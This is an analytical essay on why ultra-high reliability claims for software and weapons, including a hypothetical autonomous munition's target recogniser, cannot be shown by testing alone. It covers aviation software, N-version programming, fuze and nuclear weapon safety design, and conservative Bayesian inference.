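Software engineers ran into this problem when airliners came to depend on computers. The most quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁻⁹) flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this figure is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. The official figure left out software faults, and in the early 1990s engineers began asking whether anyone could show that software met it.

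### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take. They considered a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If failures come at a constant rate, such a computer fails once every 10¹⁰ hours on average, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once would cut this to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

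One failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software fails at most 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour takes 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, three times the average wait for a failure at that rate. The looser requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of running one copy.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely have to respond and whose responses testers can check quickly. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail in ten hours. A system that responds once a month, with each response checked in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to reach its first expected failure. A munition also responds rarely, since it attacks at most once per flight, but a live engagement takes far longer than a tenth of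 a second.

### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

Reliability growth models such as Crow-AMSAA seemed to offer a way to reduce the testing needed. Butler and Finelli tried a growth model on data from an experiment with six programs. In the first program, the probability of failing on an input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. They fitted a curve on which each further fix cuts the failure probability about fourfold.

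At ten inputs a second, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in ten hours means a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes. But testers can't fix the 23rd fault until they have seen it, and on this curve it appears about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the trend continues far below any observed failure rate.

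Faults in real software also differ greatly in how often they cause errors. In 1984 E. N. Adams of IBM analysed the faults that customers had met in the company's large mainframe systems. His data are unusual because they include how much customers used the software. IBM knew this because it charged by machine use (Jones 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*). Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. A tester would almost certainly miss any one of these faults, but a thousand of them together would cause an error about every five years.

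Testers tend to find the common faults first, so early fixes improve reliability much more than later ones. Adams found that the chance of failure on the t-th test falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. If a single fault caused all the failures, the chance that it survived would fall exponentially, which is much faster. With a 1/t decline, reaching a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing, the same increase that the rule of three gives for failure-free trials.

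Littlewood and Strigini found an even worse bargain in test data from a command-and-control system:

| Failures seen and fixed | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure | Running time ÷ average time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Nearly twelve times as much testing improved the system's reliability less than fourfold. The paper attributes this to a shortage of information rather than to the models, so better models would not help.

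Fixes can also introduce new faults. Most growth models assume that every fix works, but a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. This is one reason testers have to restart the failure-free count after a fix. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers working on some large systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### Three programs that vote

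Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing several computers and taking a majority vote of their outputs. N-version programming applies the idea to software. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority output. If three programs each fail on a fraction p of inputs, and their failures are independent, the majority fails on about 3p² of them.

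Assuming that the programs fail independently greatly lowers the estimated chance of system failure. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails on one input in a million and runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the voting system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If nobody knows how the failures overlap, the chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

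A manufacturer could make the same argument for the invented munition. Suppose it carries three separately built classifiers and attacks only when at least two recognise a launcher. About 5,200 failure-free trials would show that each classifier errs in fewer than one engagement in 1,700. If the errors were independent, the munition's failure probability p would be one in a million, and the manufacturer would avoid almost all of the three million trials.

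It is hard to show that the programs' errors are independent. A voting system fails whenever two of its programs fail together. To show this way that the system meets an ultra-high reliability requirement, testers must show that joint failures are rare enough to meet the requirement for the whole system, which takes the testing they were trying to avoid.

Butler and Finelli illustrate how a shorter test could mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who concluded that the programs were independent would then underestimate the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can therefore refute independence when failure rates are high enough to measure, but they can't confirm it at the very low rates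 that ultra-high reliability requires.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had already tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using failure rates high enough to measure. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million inputs that imitated real use.

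The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that recalculates the result, gives an expected figure of about 127 if the failures had been independent.

Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, partly because people reading the same specification misread it in the same places. Littlewood and Strigini add that even programs with nothing in common can fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

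Suppose each of the munition's three classifiers is wrong in 10% of foggy engagements and never wrong in clear weather, and that one engagement in ten is foggy. Each classifier then errs in 1% of engagements overall. If their errors were independent across all engagements, the majority would be wrong in 0.03% of them. The true rate is 0.28%, more than nine times as high, even though the classifiers' errors are independent within the fog.

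Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 opening tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The worst program that passed the opening tests later failed on about 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 tests.

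Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 224 programming problems, groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when the same model wrote every program in a group.

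A munition with three classifiers may therefore be safer than a munition with one. But the manufacturer can't calculate how much safer from separate tests of each classifier. It has to test the voting system as a whole, and the rule of three applies to that test too.

### An even chance of doing as well again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system that has never failed will keep working. They used Bayes' rule with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Without other evidence, engineers would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a billion more.

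The version for trials uses the flat prior and is easy to derive. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of completing n + m trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a munition with n failure-free trials completes m more:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For the invented munition, n is 300:

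| Further engagements | Chance of no wrongful engagement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75% |
| 300 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

After a failure-free test, the munition therefore has about a 3% chance of completing the campaign without a wrongful engagement. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 190,000 failure-free trials. The earlier calculation gave 584,000 because it required 95% confidence that p was low enough for a 95% chance of no wrongful engagements, whereas this one averages over every value p might have.

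The 3% depends heavily on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low failure rates, the same record gives about 17%. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is unrealistic, since an engineer who trusts the way a team built its software has some reason to expect a low failure rate. They therefore ask how strong that expectation would have to be for a 1,000-hour test to support an even chance of surviving a million hours. In their example, the engineer must believe before the test that the system has a 46% chance of surviving the million hours. A thousand failure-free hours then raise this to 50%, so the conclusion rests almost entirely on the prior. The same research group later developed conservative Bayesian inference to find out how little an evaluator needs to assume.

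A developer's track record gives limited support to a prior belief that its next product will be ultra-reliable. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the evaluator started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. Success here means meeting the ultra-high reliability requirement, which nobody could have confirmed for the earlier products without long use.

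### Twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier message was still valid. Reliability requirements had become stricter, but the ability to demonstrate that systems met them had not improved to match. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while designers of a proposed British reactor wanted 10⁻⁹.

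Faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable. The researchers argued that this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment imitates reality and whether the "oracle", the means of deciding if each output is correct, can be trusted. They also pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, although many people credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its buyer can pay for.

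They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence, including doubts about the assumptions behind a claim. They also said that good development practice is evidence that software may contain no faults at all, which is different from evidence that it fails less often than some stated rate. Standards tend to blur this distinction.

### Small programs and long service

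Ashmore (2014), of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that for some software the testing is practical and worth doing. One of his test set-ups ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to support a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence take about four hours. Testers can try every possible input to a very small program. Ashmore estimated that if a program takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, a 32-core computer could test all of the roughly 134 million combinations within a day.

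He also explains why a rough figure is useful. Suppose a system fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if both a program A and its mechanical backup B fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 10⁻². Engineers who assume that software almost never fails will spend their money on improving C. But if the tests support a failure probability no lower than 10⁻² for A, then A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, and the engineers should spend the money on improving A or B instead.

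Ashmore could test quickly only because a formal specification computed the right output for every case. He accepts that his approach doesn't suit software that runs continuously, for which supporting the same claim would take 4.61 million hours of testing.

Ladkin and Littlewood defended statistical testing more generally in 2016, using the same argument about unpredictable inputs as Bishop and colleagues. Daniels and Tudor disagree, giving the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

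The rule of three still holds in this example. The record supports a failure rate of at most one in about 11,700 hours, and one failure in four years is well below that. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who runs many copies, because all of them would fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor come close to the other camp's view in accepting that the statistics may apply to a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs. Ashmore could also test this kind of program in an afternoon.

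### Standards that ask for rigour instead of a rate

DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, sets stricter development and checking tasks for more critical software, but warns that completing them does not establish the software's failure rate. Its committee found that the available methods of predicting that rate "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected to the same position in an earlier edition because it meant requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that could not show the software met that requirement.

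IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, does use rates. It defines four safety integrity levels, and an optional annex lists the failure-free experience that supports each one for software that already exists:

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
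| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |

The hypothetical munition's 300 engagements would support level 1, the lowest. The manufacturer's claim of one in a million per engagement is ten times stricter than the strict end of level 4. For new software, IEC 61508 recommends more demanding development practices at each higher level, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that its users still did not agree on how much reliability those practices justified claiming.

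Aviation's best argument is its safety record. Daniels and Tudor report that, in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed to DO-178B, the earlier edition, failed to implement its requirements correctly. More than 27,000 commercial jets were in service at the time. This is strong evidence, but it came from the long operational use that Littlewood and Strigini had said would be necessary. The first of those aircraft had no such record when they entered service, and a new weapon would not have one either.

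The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in this group, because the requirements let the software push the nose fully down in response to one faulty sensor. They conclude that engineers should concentrate on writing better requirements.

### When nobody can write the specification

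The engineers in these debates mostly assumed that somebody could state the correct output for every input. Ron and colleagues could check each program against a reference implementation because the specification defined the answer. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a rocket launcher in a camera image. A developer can require the munition to attack only launchers, but that rule is about objects, and the software receives pixels. The developer instead trains the software on labelled examples, which produces a program that nobody wrote line by line.

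This makes aviation's approach hard to copy. Engineers can't check that a classifier implements its requirements correctly if the requirements don't say which images show a launcher. Mathematical proof has the same problem, because it can show only that a program matches a formal description. Even for conventional software, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) warns that real use includes situations for which the specification gives no behaviour or the wrong one. It considers the resulting failures far more common than those from simple coding errors, and often more serious. For a classifier, almost every scene outside the training examples is such a situation.

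Testers also cannot try every input. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. They cannot generate millions of real images and let a program mark the results either, because someone has to know what was in front of the camera.

Reliability growth models also fit learned software badly, because they treat each fix as the removal of one fault. Retraining a classifier on the images it got wrong can change its response to many others. If developers train several classifiers on the same images and have them vote, the classifiers will probably share errors, as the student programs did.

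Some engineers object to statistical testing on the grounds that a program is either correct or incorrect, and so has no failure rate. This objection is hard to apply to a classifier, whose developers expect errors and routinely measure how often they occur. But those measurements are also most of the evidence for the classifier's reliability. An aircraft manufacturer that can't demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing can still point to a complete specification and a rigorous check against it, which the maker of the munition doesn't have.

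Littlewood and Strigini also saw the option of designing the system around the software so that the software does not need ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let designers assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. The same approach could work for parts of the munition. The check that keeps it inside its permitted area and the logic that carries out an abort order are small programs with clear specifications, and Ashmore's methods might support a claimed failure probability of one in a million for each. They would stop the munition from attacking a van outside the area, or after an operator had called off the strike. If the van is inside the area and there is no abort order, avoiding an attack on it depends on the classifier distinguishing it from a launcher.

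## How do fuzes and nuclear weapons support one-in-a-million safety claims?

Armed forces have demanded one-in-a-million safety from parts of their weapons since at least 1968, and engineers claim to meet this demand without running three million trials. They design the weapon so that an accident requires several simple devices to fail together, then test each device separately and multiply the failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the devices fail independently, which is the hardest part to show.

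### The requirements

A fuze sets off a munition's warhead. Until the right moment, a safety and arming device keeps the warhead from exploding, often by holding a barrier between a sensitive detonator and the main explosive. The American fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, limits how often this safety system may fail:

| Phase | Fuze arms too early | Fuze fires too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | one in a million | one in a million |
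| Before a tube-launched munition leaves the tube | one in 10,000 | one in a million |
| Before the munition is a safe distance away | one in 1,000 | as low as practical |

Developers must verify these rates "to the extent practical by test and analysis". *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a set of slides from the US Army's fuze division, gives the same limits for the current edition of MIL-STD-1316, revision F. NATO's counterpart is STANAG 4187. Janow, who chaired the Army's fuze safety board, described revision F in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012) as incorporating the new NATO requirements and adding more.

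The fuze standard excludes nuclear weapons, which have their own rules. In 1968 Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set limits on the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation before launch. The limit is "1 in 10⁹ per bomb (warhead) lifetime" in normal storage and operation, and "1 in 10⁶ per warhead exposure or accident" in abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire. Under a further criterion, if the conventional explosive that surrounds the nuclear material detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

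Walske's letter also settled a disagreement about what the probabilities measured. Some agencies had calculated the chance of a detonation given an accident, while others had multiplied in the chance of the accident itself, Jason Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. It was also unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a lifetime.

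Service records alone can't show that weapons meet these limits. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. If each were a fair test, the record would rule out only detonation probabilities above about 9% per accident. Several of the weapons had no nuclear core inserted, so there were fewer than 32 fair tests.

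Fuzes have a much longer record. Fowler (1999), in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, reports that the US Navy had put more than 175,000 arming devices of one family into service since 1957 without a safety failure. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 58,000 devices, which is 17 times higher than one in a million.

### Two locks

One missile fuze that Fowler describes has two locks on a rotor that carries the detonators. At launch, electrical power from the missile releases the first lock. The second opens only when air rushing past the missile creates enough pressure to push a piston. The rotor then turns and aligns the detonators with the rest of the explosive. A fuze dropped in a warehouse is exposed to neither launch power nor fast-moving air.

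If the two locks fail independently, each needs a failure probability of only one in 1,000. Testers can show that with 2,995 failure-free trials of each lock, or about 6,000 in all, instead of three million trials of the complete fuze. They can also replace many ordinary tests with severe ones, because a latch that holds against five times the force of a normal drop should also hold against the normal force. Janow adds that the standard requires "subverted safety testing", in which testers disable one safety feature to see whether the others still protect the fuze.

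Engineers combine the results in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the faults that could cause it. If the accident requires both fault A and fault B, they multiply the two probabilities. If either fault is enough, they add the probabilities and subtract their product. For the two locks, multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 1,000 gives one in a million.

Some numbers in a fault tree come from sources other than tests. Redington lists conservative engineering judgement, historical documents and a handbook of electronic failure rates among them. Engineers can also assign a failure probability of 100% to a part that is too complicated to analyse, and Redington calls software-controlled triggers a perfect example. Even if the software always sends the firing signal at the wrong time, the accident still requires both locks to fail, so its total probability remains one in a million.

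Production is another source of doubt, because a good design can be badly made. Independent testers subject 15 devices from each production lot to extreme conditions. If all 15 pass, that rules out a defect rate above about 18%. Fowler accepts that the sample is too small to describe the lot, and he also relies on inspecting each stage of manufacture. In one case, a technician accidentally hardened a latch, which left tiny cracks in it, and did not report the mistake. The unit passed all the standard fuze tests, but the latch later broke in drop tests.

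### One cause that opens both locks

Fowler describes two safety features that only look independent. An electronic fuze requires two signals, one for the decision to launch and one for the missile's first manoeuvre, and both arrive as a steady voltage. A single stray voltage of 28 volts on the wiring can imitate both.

Suppose a shared cause like this defeats both locks once in 10,000 times. The chance that both fail is then

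10⁻⁴ + (1 − 10⁻⁴) × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

or about one in 9,900, which is a hundred times worse than the fault tree showed without the shared cause.

| Each lock fails by itself | Shared cause | Both locks fail |
|---|---|---|
| one in 1,000 | never | one in a million |
| one in 1,000 | one in 10,000 | one in 9,900 |
| one in 10,000 | one in 10,000 | one in 10,000 |
| one in 1,000 | one in a million | one in 500,000 |

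Making each lock ten times less likely to fail hardly helps, because the shared cause accounts for 99% of the failures. Even a one-in-a-million shared cause doubles the total.

Separate tests of the locks are unlikely to reveal the problem. If the stray current occurred in tests as often as in service, 6,000 tests would still have a 55% chance of missing it. Bench tests without the missile's wiring would never reveal it. Showing that shared causes are rarer than one in a million by testing the complete fuze would again take three million trials, which is also why the argument for independent programs that vote failed.

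Fuze engineers therefore use analysis to look for shared causes of failure, and remove them from the design where they can. They prefer locks that respond to different physical events, and they keep the locks' controls separate from the munition's other functions. Fowler concedes that total independence is impossible, because two locks in the same housing both depend on it.

### Goldsboro

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidentally detonating a new type of bomb a "negligible factor", partly because setting one off required four separate control mechanisms. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) compares this assurance with an accident three years later, when a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina and the break-up began the arming process on both.

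The 1961 Goldsboro accident activated or damaged three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only a low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. On the other bomb, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts that the bomb needed to explode. *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) quotes Sandia engineers who knew of about 30 other incidents in which such a switch had operated inadvertently.

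If each of four mechanisms had independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in an accident, the chance of at least three failing in the same accident would have been about four in a billion. A shared cause is a much better explanation, since an aircraft breaking apart pulls out pins, releases bombs and connects loose wires all at once.

At the end of the 1960s, Sandia engineers began heating and damaging components to see what would happen. Weaver describes a room of burned circuit boards that the engineers showed to visiting officials. Boards that were supposed to block electricity had melted and connected new circuits, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Earlier safety claims had assumed that such parts would fail harmlessly.

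The engineers responded with a design approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. A metal barrier surrounds the parts that can detonate the weapon, and electricity can enter only through switches called strong links. A strong link opens only for a complex pattern of signals that is very unlikely to occur naturally, and the weapon does not store the pattern. If the wrong pattern arrives, the switch locks permanently.

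A long fire could still destroy both strong links. The designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature. Wolfgang compares it to an ice cream bar next to a steel combination lock. The fire disables the weapon before it threatens the strong links, so the design does not rely on the two strong links being independent in a fire.

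### What the Drell panel found

In the House Armed Services Committee's report *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed these claims for Congress and accepted the logic of the design. Analysis and tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail less than once in 1,000 times over a very broad range of conditions, so the design needed two independent strong links. The panel wanted every weapon to have the system, but only 52% of the stockpile did.

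The panel was more sceptical of the resulting numbers. Nobody can model every detail of a weapon or foresee every accident, and the panel called it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a risk is as low as one in a million or one in a billion. Some weapons lacked the data for a credible safety analysis.

Some of the earlier calculations were also wrong. Until the late 1980s, computers could simulate an accidental explosion only in two dimensions. Three-dimensional simulations of the same warheads then showed that some had a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation than experts had believed.

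A warhead on the Trident II missile could meet Walske's criterion for its explosive and still be unsafe in a loading accident. The criterion concerns a detonation that starts at one point. But the warheads sit around the third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate, and fragments of the motor might hit a warhead's explosive in several places at once.

Officials had also treated the absence of disasters as evidence of safety. Reviewers in the mid-1970s could not predict the probability of a detonation in some abnormal conditions for any weapon in the stockpile. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that they could carry out more studies and improve the weapons gradually, since no accidental detonation had occurred. The Drell panel wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that a weapon was safe. It also recommended that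 "red teams" independent of the designers search for possible accidents that the analysis had missed.

The panel's objections concern the precision of the claims and don't show that the method is useless. The designs the method favoured have probably made accidents much less dangerous. Weaver reports that specialists at a 2012 workshop were generally not very worried about the safety of existing American warheads.

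### Arming, time limits and boundaries

An autonomous weapon can use an ordinary fuze as its arming device, so the whole method applies to that device. It extends almost as easily to a time limit. Janow reports that revision F requires electrically fired fuzes to drain their firing energy once their operating lifetime has expired. The invented munition could similarly use two separate timers, each of which disconnects the warhead. If each timer failed once in 1,000 flights and the two shared no clock, battery or software, the chance of an attack after the deadline would be about one in a million per flight.

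The geographic limit is harder because a boundary has no physical effect that a simple device can sense, so the munition has to calculate its position. If the boundary check uses the same position estimate as the steering, an error that takes the munition outside the area will also make the check place it inside. Fowler rejects a similar arrangement in fuzes, where the guidance computer signals that launch has occurred. The computer would need a safety failure rate of one in a million, which he considers too expensive in most cases.

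A separate navigation sensor would help, though a jammer might affect both sensors if they rely on satellites. The timers set a cruder limit that no jammer can change. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and loses its firing energy after 30 minutes cannot attack anything more than 50 kilometres from its launch point in still air.

### Why target recognition does not fit the method

Engineers can identify the most severe test for a lock because it has a single function and they understand the forces on it. Nobody can rank images in the same way for a learned target recogniser. A recogniser that correctly ignores a van in thick fog may still attack one in bright sunshine with an unusual shadow, so passing a hard test does not imply passing easier ones.

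Strong links also depend on a signal that engineers chose because accidents do not produce it. The developer of a recogniser can't choose what a rocket launcher looks like, and some civilian lorries look very similar. An enemy can also make other objects resemble launchers. Radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy look for a more distinctive signal, but the enemy controls the equipment that emits it.

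A recogniser has no natural equivalent of a weak link either. A weak link works because fire reliably melts a part designed to melt, but fog or a damaged sensor may leave the software confidently giving a wrong answer. Developers can add a check that blocks attacks when images look unfamiliar, but they must then measure that check's error rate too.

The fuze standard's limits stop applying once the munition is safely away from friendly forces, and Fowler notes that the standard normally leaves out the function that detects the target. A wrongful engagement inside the permitted area and before the deadline happens after every lock has opened as intended. If an engineer draws a fault tree for this accident and assigns the recogniser a failure probability of 100%, as Redington does for software triggers, the total stays at 100% because the accident doesn't require any other device to fail. Using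 the limit from the 300 failure-free trials instead gives 1%. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise one-in-a-million arming safety, and a buyer could easily mistake that figure for the chance of hitting the wrong target.

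## Does conservative Bayesian inference reduce the number of trials needed?

Nobody has found a way to split a target recogniser's errors into small parts that can be tested separately, as engineers do with a fuze's failures. But armies usually know something about a weapon before they test it. Engineers have watched its development and tested its components, and they can use Bayes' rule to combine that knowledge with the trial results. A strong enough prior could in principle replace trials that nobody can run.

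But the prior may contain assumptions that nobody has evidence for. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), an evaluator therefore states only the few beliefs she can defend, then calculates with the worst prior consistent with them.

### How a complete prior can decide the result

The evaluator who gave even odds to failure probabilities of one in a million and one in a thousand became 57% sure of the manufacturer's claim after the 300 failure-free trials. If her alternative had been 5% instead of one in a thousand, the same trials would have made her more than 99.9999% sure. If it had been two in a million, she would have stayed at almost exactly 50%. Her answer depends on the alternative she assumes, and she has no evidence for that assumption.

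A complete prior must assign a probability to every possible range of p, so it contains many assumptions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that evaluators often choose a prior because it is mathematically convenient. This does little harm when data are plentiful, but when testers have seen few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the answer.

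Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example in which conservative inference requires more trials. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free uses of a program support a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only three facts about the flat prior: how much belief it puts in a probability of failure per use below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the worst prior that shares those three facts, the same conclusion takes 46,861 failure-free uses, about 42,000 more, because it no longer relies on the flat prior's exact shape.

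### What 99% confidence is worth

Bishop and colleagues introduced CBI in 2011, partly in response to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The software half of its protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. They then seemed to reason, in part, that because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure. Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is justified.

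Suppose an evaluator has confidence 1 − x that p is below y, and will say nothing more. The chance that the next engagement is wrongful is the average of p over her beliefs. To make this average as high as her statement allows, put the confident part of her belief at y itself and all of her doubt at p = 1, a munition that always attacks the wrong thing. The average is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

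The doubt x usually dominates the result. An evaluator who is 99% confident that the munition's p is below one in a million must still allow for a 1% chance of a wrongful engagement next time. Even lowering y to zero would leave that 1%. To treat one in 1,000 as the true figure, she would need 99.91% confidence that p is below one in 10,000. To treat one in a million as the true figure, she would need her doubt to be less than one in a million.

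Failure-free trials lower this bound quickly, because a munition that always fails cannot pass even one. After n trials, the worst case puts the doubt on a failure probability near 1/n, which is low enough for the munition to have a fair chance of passing every trial and high enough to raise the bound. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. The bound on the failure probability is 1.05% before testing and 0.057% after only 50 failure-free demands.

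The table applies the method to the 10,000-engagement campaign for evaluators with different degrees of doubt that p is below one in a million.

| Doubt before testing | Wrongful engagements to allow for on average, before testing | After 300 failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.13 |

These are large improvements for 300 trials. An evaluator with 1% doubt would need only about 3,700 trials to bring the failure probability she must allow for down to two in a million. But she was 99% sure of the manufacturer's claim before testing began, and the trials only removed the most damaging possibilities from the remaining 1%.

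This bound also never falls below y, however many trials the munition passes. Bishop and colleagues show that it can fall below y if the evaluator gives some probability to p being exactly zero. They think experts would find it easier to say that a simple, formally verified program may be completely correct than to say that a complex one will fail extremely rarely. This reasoning could apply to the munition's abort logic, but hardly to its recogniser.

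### Confidence that p is below one in a million

A buyer may care less about the average than about whether the munition meets its requirement. Suppose the requirement is that p be at most b, and the evaluator's only belief is that p is at most ε, a value below b, with probability θ. Confidence here means the probability she assigns, after the trials, to p being at most b, which differs from its meaning in the rule of three.

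As before, Bayes' rule weights each possible p by (1 − p)ⁿ. Her confidence is the weight at or below b divided by the total weight. The worst prior makes the weight at or below b as small as possible and the weight above it as large as possible. It therefore puts the whole of θ at ε, the value in the believed range that is least likely to pass. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because belief between ε and b would count in the manufacturer's favour, and munitions much worse than b would probably have failed. Her confidence is then at least

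θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues proved in 2019 that no prior consistent with the evaluator's belief gives a lower value. The trials multiply her prior odds, θ/(1 − θ), by ((1 − ε)/(1 − b))ⁿ, which for small probabilities is about e^(n(b − ε)). A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An evaluator who starts at 50% therefore needs the trials to multiply her odds by 19, while one who starts at 90%, or 9 to 1, needs them only to roughly double her odds.

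The table sets ε at a tenth of the required limit.

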